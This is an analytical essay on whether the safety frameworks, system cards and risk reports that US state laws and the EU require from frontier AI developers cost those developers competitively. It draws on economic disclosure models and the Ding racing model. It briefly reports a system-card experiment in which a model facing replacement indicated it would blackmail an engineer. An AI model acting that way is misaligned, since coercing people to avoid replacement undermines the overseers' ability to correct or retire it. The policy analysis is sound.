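# The Competitive Cost of Publishing Frontier AI Risk Management Documents

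## What AI developers must publish, and why it is said to cost little

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Several of them publish documents on how they handle the most serious risks of those models, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that its developer can no longer control. They began doing so voluntarily, but California made part of the practice compulsory from January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The companies under these laws compete hard with one another, and their competitors can read whatever they publish for the public's benefit. Supporters of the laws respond that publishing places very little burden on the companies, since the documents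 already exist and rivals know most of what is in them.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A frontier AI framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. A typical framework defines capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give an untrained person expert-level help with a chemical weapon. It also describes the tests for such a capability, the safeguards the developer promises to apply once a model has it, and who in the company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have comparable frameworks.

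Developers release a system card with a particular model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. (The American laws call the required version a transparency report, and the EU calls it a model report.) System cards can be very specific. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic's researchers described an experiment in which they told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair; the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), cited that experiment as a reason for concern and observed that system cards vary widely in detail between developers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers now routinely report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro,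 which test how well a model does AI research and software engineering.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer estimates how much risk its models currently pose and presents evidence for that estimate. It may draw on material that no system card contains. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic gave internal documents to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation.

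### The laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, have heavier duties.

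A large developer must write a framework, follow it and publish it on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers have to include only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the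 requirement.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that SB 53 sets no standard for how detailed these disclosures must be. A developer worried about its rivals can therefore limit what it reveals to them by writing in general terms, even before redacting anything.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries and reports of safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. In September 2025, days before passage, legislators removed that provision and a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty by 90%.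 The committee described these changes as a response to opponents' concerns, which included trade secrets. But in the finding they wrote into the act to justify the secrecy, legislators cited only risks to public safety and to the handling of incidents, so the removal of the publication provision is weak evidence that they were worried about competition.

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and must keep the full text for five years. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because its owner keeps it secret. SB 53 does not define the term, so developers have to rely on general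 trade-secret law. No official is assigned to compare the redacted and full versions, and critics complain that redactions go unchecked. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told legislators that they would rather have a plain exemption for confidential information than a right to redact it and then explain why.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ten subjects, the same contents for the transparency report, and the same grounds and conditions for redaction. However, New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how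 it "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" it. Unlike California's law, New York's also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add publication requirements by regulation, without a new statute, and have developers send it their frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, goes further than either. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which described the bill before it was signed, reported that developers would have to post a summary of the findings and the report itself within 30 days of receiving the audit. They could redact trade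 secrets and material that is sensitive for cybersecurity or for public or national security. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency would also get the redacted report, not the full one. Because the developer does not write the audit report, it cannot keep the report vague as it can its own framework.

Law firms agree that the audits are not required until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the framework, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists only the audit as starting late.

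In the EU, the main text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories send a full framework, and a model report for each covered model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report must describe how the model is used to build and test other models, a provision that Charnock and colleagues single out. Signatories have to publish only summarised versions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out whatever would weaken their safeguards, and also "sensitive commercial information", which is a looser test than trade secrecy. Compared with California's rules, the Code gives the regulator more information but may well give the public less.

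| | Applies from | Goes to the regulator only | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Incident reports | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
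| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Full framework and model reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's original penalty figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The American fines are small for companies of this size. If a developer expected to lose tens of millions of dollars because rivals read a passage, a single fine would not by itself stop it from withholding that passage, but concern for its reputation or the prospect of several violations at once might.

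Congress may replace the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that both would override all three state laws and require outside evaluations of AI companies' models and practices. Neither was law when Hashim wrote on 19 October 2026.

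### The case that publication is cheap

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of academics and policy experts what California should do instead. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out a "trust but verify" approach, which lets companies design their own risk management but has them disclose the evidence behind it. This approach led to SB 53. It has since shaped the laws of New York and Illinois as well, according to *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 one year on (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

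In section 3.4 of their report, Bommasani and colleagues discuss values that people often set against transparency, such as trade secrets and innovation. They accept that other fields face real trade-offs between these values and transparency, but argue that AI is too immature to face them yet. In their view, neither individual companies nor the industry has reached the "Pareto frontier", the point where gaining on one value requires giving up some of another, and until then the public can learn more with little or no loss to other values.

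Two claims support the view that publishing costs developers little. The first, about trade secrets, is that a developer can publish what its competitors already know "with minimal, if any, cost to competitive advantage", and can give commercially sensitive material to the government instead, provided that the government keeps it safe. The second, about innovation, is that companies already produce much of the information for their own operations, so sharing it costs much less than it seems to. The government can lower the cost further with a good reporting system and by not asking for the same information twice.

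Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers have room to be more open, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on what they make public. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about safeguards. Much is therefore missing, but the scores don't establish that publishing it would do little competitive harm, because developers that withheld only the information whose release would help their rivals would also score low.

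The strongest version of the argument combines these claims with the design of the laws. A developer needs thresholds, tests and safeguards for its own decisions, so it would have the framework and test results even if it didn't publish them. Rivals run the same public benchmarks and have read one another's earlier system cards. If a passage does contain something they don't know, the developer may redact it, and it reports on the most sensitive subject, its internal use of models, to the state in confidence. The published material should therefore be useful to the public while giving competitors almost nothing they can use.

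The companies' own conduct lends some support to the claim that publishing does developers little competitive harm. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers were already doing, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices "while vigorously competing at the frontier". This is fair, but it covers only what these companies chose to publish, which was presumably what they could reveal without much harm. It is therefore better evidence about a law like SB 53, which lets developers choose the level of detail, than about a law that sets the level itself.

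In July of that year, Anthropic had called for legislation requiring large developers to publish a framework and a system card, with redactions for sensitive information. It argued that a law would make the industry's best practices standard and keep developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Anthropic has an interest in such a law, since a company that already publishes a good deal loses less from a mandate than a rival that publishes little.

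The second reason is also hard to reconcile with the idea that publication is nearly free. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition might increasingly push developers to "dial back" their work on safety and disclosure. If disclosure cost nothing, competition would give developers no reason to cut it. However, Anthropic was referring to safety and disclosure together, and the testing and safeguards may be the expensive part. Its solution was a level playing field, where all rivals bear the cost and none falls behind because of it.

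### What the argument leaves open

The claim about trade secrets is close to true by definition, because a developer loses nothing by publishing what its competitors already know. Bommasani and colleagues don't try to measure how much of a framework, a system card or a risk report competitors already know, and that question remains open.

The claim that publishing costs little because companies already possess the information addresses only the cost of producing it. A developer that has written a risk assessment for its own use has already borne that cost, but it may still lose profit if competitors learn from the published assessment and use what they learn. Economists and accountants call this lost profit a proprietary cost. For example, a company already has a list of its customers and could send it to a competitor in a minute, but doing so would be costly.

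Some disclosures by AI developers could plausibly cause such losses. Charnock and colleagues considered how rivals could use each item that developers might disclose about the models they use internally. The share of computing power a company devotes to internal work would reveal its research strategy. Information about how its internal models relate to its public ones could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. An account of where in the training process a company uses its models could expose its working methods or give rivals a new idea. A visible shift of computing power towards internal research might push competitors to speed up their own.

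Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can manage most of these risks through high-level summaries, short publication delays, and confidential disclosure to regulators or auditors. These measures all keep details from competitors, at least for a while, so the conclusion that disclosure can be safe applies only to restricted disclosure. The researchers reason about what rivals could do but do not measure what any company has lost. They note that some of this information is already public without evident harm. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug training runs, and Anthropic has reported that staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model.

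Proprietary cost is one of five costs that the debate tends to conflate. An argument that rules out one of them may not rule out the others.

Bommasani and colleagues were considering the cost of writing the documents, and a developer with an established framework has already done most of that writing. The laws add to it by requiring a yearly review, reasons for every material change, and a quarterly summary for the state. The three state laws are so similar that one set of documents may meet most of the requirements of all three.

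Legal review and redaction are another cost. Before each document is published, someone has to read it, decide which passages qualify as trade secrets or security risks, and draft a justification for each redaction. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license other companies' proprietary information under confidentiality agreements, and that SB 53's right to redact extends only to published documents, which leaves developers in a difficult position over what they submit to the state. More careful redaction reveals less to rivals but increases legal fees.

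The proprietary cost of a disclosure depends on who reads it and what they can do with it. When a law binds every competitor equally, each can at least read what the others publish. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue under $500 million publishes only basic facts about its models but can study everything that large developers release. The trade associations that opposed the bill's revenue threshold cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a highly influential model, although their argument was about risk, not imitation.

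Publishing these documents creates legal and political risks that don't come from competitors. Under SB 53 a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it, so the attorney general can enforce every specific promise in the document. Plaintiffs can use safety records too. Charnock and colleagues add that a company which admits to running its models with little human oversight may attract public and regulatory attention, and concede that summaries can't fully remove this risk. Bommasani and colleagues expect the opposite effect overall, since they think a company that can show it met the industry's standards will face less litigation. Redaction is of limited use against these risks because the law does not list embarrassment or liability among the permitted grounds. A company worried about either therefore has some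 reason to present its concern as one about trade secrets.

Finally, people who expect outsiders to read a risk assessment may state their doubts less frankly, or look less hard for problems that they would have to report. That would hurt both the public, which loses the information, and the developer, which needs candid assessments to make good decisions. But expecting outside readers could also improve their work. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit.

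California's official estimates include none of the five because they cover only the state's own spending, not developers' expenses. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of SB 53 for the floor vote, repeats the Assembly Appropriations Committee's figures. The Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year to receive and review reports, and the Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to reassess the law's definitions. If the Department of Justice hires enforcement staff, that could cost at least the low hundreds of thousands. New York will charge large developers pro rata shares of its new office's running costs, which they will pay regardless of what their documents reveal.

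## What economic models predict when a rival reads the disclosure

If publishing cost a company nothing, it would usually have good reason to publish even without a law. Economists start from this result, and they added proprietary costs to their models because real companies withhold so much. The models can show what an AI developer's loss depends on when a competitor reads its system card, and how that loss changes when a law makes several competitors publish at once, but they can't put a dollar figure on it.

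### Why companies would reveal everything if it were free

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more disclose theirs to employers. Employers will expect a student who doesn't disclose to have a 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by disclosing. Once they do, employers expect only 2.45 from students who still don't, so everyone above 2.45 discloses too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the student at the very bottom has nothing to gain from disclosing.

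For a company, the grade corresponds to its private information about its own value, and the employer corresponds to investors. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) lists the usual assumptions behind the result: everyone knows that the company has the information, whatever it discloses is true, and it cares how financial markets value it. Where unravelling works, companies disclose voluntarily, so a disclosure law is redundant.

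The assumption that everyone knows the company has the information is doubtful for AI developers. Outsiders often can't tell a developer that never ran a particular test from one that ran it and disliked the result. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, modelled this situation and found that companies with bad news can hide among those with no news. In their models, only companies with worse than average information do this. A law requiring every large developer to summarize its risk assessments removes some of that cover, so it could change what the public learns even if rivals learned nothing useful. A developer's silence is also not good evidence of a proprietary cost, since the developer might have no result to report or might be hiding a bad one.

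### What happens when disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure also stops the unravelling. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives a simple version. A company knows its own value, v. Investors know only that v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the company publishes v, investors believe it, but disclosing costs the company c. If it stays silent, investors pay the average value of the companies that stay silent.

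Suppose that every company with a value below some threshold T stays silent. Their average value is T/2, so investors pay T/2 for each of them. A company whose value is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with T − c, and staying silent, which brings it T/2. Setting the two equal gives T = 2c, so a company publishes only if its value is at least twice the cost of disclosure. At c = 0.1, the lowest fifth of companies stay silent. At c = 0.3, the lowest three-fifths do. At c = 0.5 or more, no company publishes, because even one with the highest possible value would keep at most 0.5 after paying the cost, and investors already pay 0.5 for a company they know nothing about.

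Verrecchia (1983) sets out the original version, in which investors also pay less for a company whose value is uncertain. Smith leaves out this discount as unimportant for the main result.

The example also shows how much cost a mandate adds. At c = 0.1, four-fifths of companies would have published anyway, so a law imposes a new cost of 0.1 on the remaining fifth, an average of 0.02 per company. At c = 0.4, only one-fifth would have published, and the law adds an average of 0.32. For any c up to 0.5, the average added cost is 2c², so doubling the proprietary cost quadruples the added cost. A law therefore adds more cost on subjects where fewer companies publish voluntarily.

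Before it knows its own v, a company in this model would rather commit never to disclose. Disclosure makes investors pay more for some companies and less for others, but the average price before costs stays the same, and every company that publishes loses c. Smith points out that the effect on society may differ, because if c is a proprietary cost, some of what the publisher loses may benefit others.

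Critics often object that the model's cost of disclosure, c, is the same whatever the company discloses, though a company with a remarkable result presumably has more to lose than one with a dull result. Smith accepts a constant cost for some kinds of information, including details that matter for a competitor's technological development. Much of what an AI developer might reveal in a safety document fits that description, such as a method for testing a model or a way to make a safeguard cheaper to run.

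### When rivals and investors read the same document

Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model replaces the fixed cost with a competitor who decides whether to act. Investors and the competitor read the same disclosure. Good news raises what investors will pay, but sufficiently good news also leads the competitor to take a step that harms the company, such as entering its market.

Take v between 0 and 1 again. Suppose that the competitor acts whenever it believes v to be at least 0.7, and that this costs the company 0.5. There is then an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone, with the following pattern:

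| Company's value | What it does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Stays silent | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Publishes | Its full value |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Stays silent | 0.4 |
| Above 0.9 | Publishes, and the competitor acts | Its value minus 0.5 |

The silent companies are worth 0.4 on average, so investors pay 0.4 for each of them and the competitor leaves them alone. A company worth 0.8 would keep only 0.3 if it published, so it does better to stay silent like the weak ones, and readers can't tell strong silent companies from weak ones. In the same way, a developer that says nothing about a test may have a poor result or one that a rival would want to know.

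Suijs notes that equilibria of this kind don't always exist in Wagenhofer's model, while one with full disclosure always does. But full disclosure becomes impossible when Suijs adds a small fixed cost of making the disclosure, such as an auditor's fee. With a competitor who acts when it believes v to be at least 0.6, and does 0.4 or more of damage, companies can all stay silent at a fixed cost of 0.1, compared with 0.5 when there is no competitor. So even if AI developers' documents are cheap to produce, the production cost can still affect the decision to disclose when there is also a proprietary cost, and the two can't be judged entirely separately.

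*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models a company already in a market and another that is considering entering. Disclosing good news about demand pleases investors but may attract the newcomer, while disclosing bad news may keep it out but lowers the company's valuation. As Smith explains, the company discloses everything if the newcomer will probably enter anyway, because the market is known to be promising or entry is cheap. Staying silent can be better if the newcomer is undecided and the disclosure might sway it. The leading AI developers have already entered the market, so a document that merely confirms there is money in AI would do its publisher little harm. The passages that matter are those that would change what an existing competitor does next.

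Darrough and Stoughton concluded that the threat of entry encourages voluntary disclosure. Darrough later wrote that the model's design gave disproportionate weight to the wish to deter entry. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, Verrecchia (2001) cites work in which more competition among existing competitors leads to less disclosure. So there is no general theorem that competition makes companies secretive.

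### How a harmless disclosure can give away a secret

Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, modelled managers who hold both harmless information and secrets whose disclosure would hurt the firm. If the two are related, readers can infer some of the secret from the harmless information, so the manager may withhold that too.

Suppose an AI developer's framework commits it to running a particular biological-weapons test on a model in training once the model passes a certain size, and rivals know this. If the developer publishes the date of the test, its rivals learn that a large new model is on the way and can estimate when it will arrive. A lawyer who checked the document one passage at a time would see no reason to remove the date, because the fact that the test took place is not a trade secret and reveals nothing about how to build a model.

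This makes redaction a less complete solution. A developer can argue under SB 53 that it has to remove a harmless passage to protect a secret one, and sometimes it will be right, but readers can't tell when the argument is just an excuse. If the developer redacts more than it needs to out of caution, the public loses harmless information along with the secrets.

Verrecchia notes that compulsory disclosure may also give companies more reason to disclose other things voluntarily. Based on Dye's argument, this could happen because once the law has forced a company to reveal a secret, the company no longer has a reason to withhold harmless information that would have hinted at it.

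### What changes when competitors must publish too

In the models of Verrecchia and Wagenhofer, one company discloses and the others only read. But a law makes several companies publish, so each can also read the others' documents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, each lose $3 million in profit when the other reads their document and gain $2 million from reading the other's.

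| Who publishes | A's profit changes by | B's profit changes by |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −3 | +2 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

A loses 3 if it publishes alone but only 1 if its rival publishes too. If A considered only its own document when estimating its loss under a law that binds both, its estimate would be three times too high.

The law's effect also depends on whether each company was already publishing. If neither was, each loses 1. If A was and B was not, A moves from −3 to −1 and gains 2, while B moves from +2 to −1 and loses 3. A then has good reason to support the law and B to oppose it, although they face the same proprietary cost. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore consistent with publication having a substantial cost.

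A competitor exempt from the law can read others' disclosures without having to publish its own. If the law covers A and exempts B, A is back at −3 and B gains 2. If the law covers both but exempts a third company, C, which can use their documents as well as A and B can use each other's, C gains 4. If each reader does the same damage, A and B each lose a further 3 and end up at −4. Smaller developers are largely in C's position under SB 53. How much this matters depends on whether any of them is capable enough to use what it reads.

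The publisher loses more than the rival gains, usually because competition passes part of the benefit on to customers through lower prices or better products. Part of the companies' combined loss is therefore a gain for customers, and a government weighing the law should not count all of it as waste.

If the two numbers are swapped, so that each developer loses 2 by publishing and gains 3 from the other's document, both would be better off by 1 under a mandate. Without one, neither would publish, because it would lose 2 by doing so whatever the other did. Darrough found a similar case, in which two companies decide how much to produce and each has private information about demand. If a company reveals that demand is strong, its competitor produces more and pushes the price down, so neither would commit to disclosing. But each could plan its production better if it knew what the other knew.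 A rule that makes both disclose can leave both companies and their customers better off. Smith adds that the companies gain only if their products are different enough.

The result changes with the kind of information and the kind of competition. When companies compete by setting prices and their private information is about their own costs, they again prefer not to commit to disclosure, because a company that reveals low costs leads its competitor to expect a price cut and lower prices first. Darrough found no such clear gain for everyone from forcing these companies to disclose. Companies that set quantities would commit to revealing their costs, and companies that set prices would commit to revealing demand, so a law would add little in those two cases.

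These companies are alike and trade forecasts, so neither has much more to teach than the other, but AI developers differ in know-how. Suppose a technical leader loses 5 when a follower reads its document and gains only 1 from reading the follower's, while the follower gains 4 and loses 1. When both publish, the leader ends up at −4 and the follower at +3. The law therefore moves the follower closer to the leader even though it treats them identically. But a company may lead in training models and lag in testing them for biological risks, so it too has something to learn. And a follower that is years behind may lack the computing power or staff to use what it reads.

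### A safety warning that speeds up a rival

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety with a model of two laboratories. Laboratory A tests its AI system and sometimes finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to discover serious flaws in widely used software. When it does, it either issues a public warning or says nothing. A warning lets outside defenders protect themselves, perhaps by patching the software, and A benefits because an accident would hurt A too. Laboratory B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run.

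B learns from A's warning that the danger is real and that rushing is riskier for B too, which is a reason to be careful. B can also infer that A has probably reached a milestone, even though the warning contains no technical detail, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. That is a reason to hurry if B can still catch up. B speeds up when it is confident enough that A is advanced.

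A anticipates this. If A is advanced, it loses more when B speeds up because it has a valuable lead. So of two laboratories with identical evidence of danger, the advanced one is more likely to keep quiet. B allows for that, and infers less about A's progress from a voluntary warning than it would from a finding picked at random. B can't profitably speed up after every warning, because so many advanced laboratories would then withhold warnings that most warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. In equilibrium, B speeds up after only some warnings.

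In Ding's numerical example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. B loses 6 by speeding up after a warning, and half of that loss is the extra risk from the confirmed danger. B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if A is not, so speeding up is worthwhile only if B is at least 60% sure that A is advanced. A gains 4 from issuing a warning. If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. A also loses between 0 and 12 by preparing the evidence, with every amount equally likely.

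B speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose about 1.8 in lead by issuing a warning, and does so only if preparing the evidence costs less than about 2.2, which happens 18% of the time. Other laboratories expect to lose only 0.6, so they issue warnings when preparation costs up to 3.4, and 28% of them report their dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories end up issuing 60% of the warnings, the share at which B does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

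Of the 4 that A gets for a warning, only 0.75 is A's own benefit from a safer world. The rest is an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Without that reward, B speeds up after only 11% of warnings, but only about 3% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding and 5% of the others issue one. A larger reward leads to more warnings but also more racing. When A gets 7 in total, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others issue a warning, and B speeds up after every one. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories rises only from 60% to 61%. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see that there were more of them but miss the change in B's behaviour.

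Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if A benefits from them only through a lower risk to itself. A loses from B's extra speed, so it gives a warning only when the lower risk outweighs that loss. This result doesn't extend to a law that requires publication, because the developer can't stay silent when publishing would do harm.

B's reaction in this model doesn't depend on any trade secret. Even if A redacted every technical detail, B would still infer from the finding itself that A was advanced. The redaction rules in the state laws are designed for information that a competitor can copy. They do little to prevent this kind of inference unless the developer also hides the danger, which is what the laws are most meant to make public.

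### The case for reporting in confidence

Ding then lets A report to defenders through a confidential channel that B can't observe. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders and so protects people somewhat less, which makes it worth 3.75 to A instead of 4. Going public therefore gains an advanced laboratory only 0.25 more, and it loses 3 if B speeds up, so it will go public only if the chance of that is no more than 0.25 divided by 3, or about 8%. If B sped up more often, advanced laboratories would all report in confidence, and B would have no reason to speed up after a public warning. The rate of acceleration after a public warning therefore drops from 61% to 8%. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, about 31% of the advanced ones now report it, two-thirds of them in public, and 33% of the others report it, all in public.

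The same parameters can be applied to compulsory reporting, whether public or confidential. Ding notes that if a law made A publish its findings, B would see them unfiltered. Because 70% of them would come from advanced laboratories, B would speed up every time. The voluntary cases in the table are Ding's own results. The compulsory cases follow from the same parameters, assuming that laboratories keep running the same tests and confidential reports never leak.

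| How A reports dangerous findings | How often B speeds up after a public warning | Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily, in public only | 61% | −0.02 |
| Voluntarily, in public or in confidence | 8% | −0.16 |
| By law, in public | 100% | +0.20 |
| By law, in confidence | No public warnings | −0.40 |

The risk of an accident is 3.6% with no reporting, so none of these changes is large. Their direction depends on the parameters Ding chose. When there is a real danger, Ding assumes that a public warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 points and that B's extra speed raises it by 4. If the warning lowered it by 5 points, compulsory publication would reduce the overall risk by 0.20 points instead of increasing it. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from data, so the 61% and the 8% are not forecasts.

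The argument for a confidential channel is still reasonable, but it requires recipients who can act on the danger and don't compete with the sender. Existing arrangements only partly meet these conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have a voluntary agreement to share information, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. A report to the Forum may stay out of the press, but if it goes to the other members, it reaches the rivals whose reaction Ding is worried about.

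Such a club has an advantage over a public mandate. Darrough observes that a trade association can keep its information from non-members, while disclosures required by a regulator are mostly public. In the example with A, B and C, a club of A and B would leave each of them at −1 and give C nothing. But competitors who exchange sensitive information risk trouble under antitrust law, which forbids them to coordinate in ways that harm customers. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of this may deter developers from working together on safety, and reports that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what is allowed.

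Large developers send summaries of internal-use risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, and full model reports go to the EU's AI Office. Neither office competes with developers, so these documents are closer to Ding's confidential channel. However, Ding's defenders act on what they receive, for example by patching software. If an office only files a summary, the information stays secret but adds no protection, and the model gives no reason to prefer that to publication. The model also leaves out other purposes of publishing, such as letting outsiders judge a developer's safeguards.

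### When news of progress discourages rivals

Ding's result depends most on B believing that it can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of A's progress would make extra effort less worthwhile for B. Advanced laboratories would then have more reason to disclose than others, the opposite of Ding's example. The result also depends on how closely danger is tied to progress. If advanced laboratories accounted for 60% or less of dangerous findings, instead of 70%, B would never speed up after a warning.

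Other economists have modelled races in which disclosure deters rivals. Ding cites two working papers from 2026, one by Kocourek and Kováč and the other by Shao, Wu and Zhang. In the first, a company announces an interim breakthrough when this will persuade its rival to give up. In the second, a milestone shows both that the project is feasible and that the company is further ahead, and companies disclose it when evidence of their lead discourages rivals more than evidence of feasibility encourages them. On these assumptions, publication can be profitable, apart from any public benefit.

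Smith suggests that the most important question about any disclosure may be whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitor. A competitor may retreat if the company reveals that it has cut its own costs or made great technical progress, but will expand if the company reveals that customers want more of what both of them sell. A safety document can contain both kinds of news, along with knowledge that a competitor can copy. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a working paper on companies that invent better production processes, combines two of these effects in one model. A competitor that learns of the invention is discouraged because the inventor has become more efficient, but encouraged because it can use part of the invention itself.

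For an AI developer, this suggests separating results from methods. A high score on a software engineering test shows that a developer is ahead, but not how it got there. A description of how the developer trained the model or filtered its training data is more useful to a rival. Developers readily publish benchmark scores, which fits this distinction but could also reflect a wish to attract customers. Either way, it suggests they don't think all news of their progress harms their competitive position. A law that requires test results may therefore disadvantage them less than one that requires an equally long account of their methods.

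Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger. Verrecchia wrote that results in this field depend heavily on the modelling assumptions, and Smith makes the same complaint about models of competition between producers, which are hard to test for that reason. Ding offers two real episodes. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a warning about its ability to find software flaws, OpenAI expanded its existing cybersecurity programme, but public records don't show whether the announcement changed its plans. In the second, clearer episode, OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Here, news of a competitor's progress made a leading developer move faster, but it came through rumour, which no disclosure law controls.

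## Surveys and company filings: why firms withhold information

To learn how much companies worry about rivals reading their documents, researchers can ask managers or study what companies remove from documents that the law makes them publish. Most of this work concerns American companies and their investors. The contracts that these companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are a useful comparison for safety documents under SB 53, because in both cases the law calls for publication but lets the company black out what competitors could use.

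### What managers say

In a survey published in 2005, the finance researchers Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked American executives why they limit the financial information they disclose voluntarily. They e-mailed 3,174 executives and handed out forms at a conference in New York. About one in ten people responded, and they came from 401 companies. The figures below come from the roughly 300 respondents at publicly traded companies.

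| Reason for limiting voluntary disclosure | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a precedent that may be hard to continue | 70% | 15% |
| Avoid giving away secrets or harming competitive position | 59% | 25% |
| Avoid lawsuits if forecasts turn out wrong | 46% | 26% |
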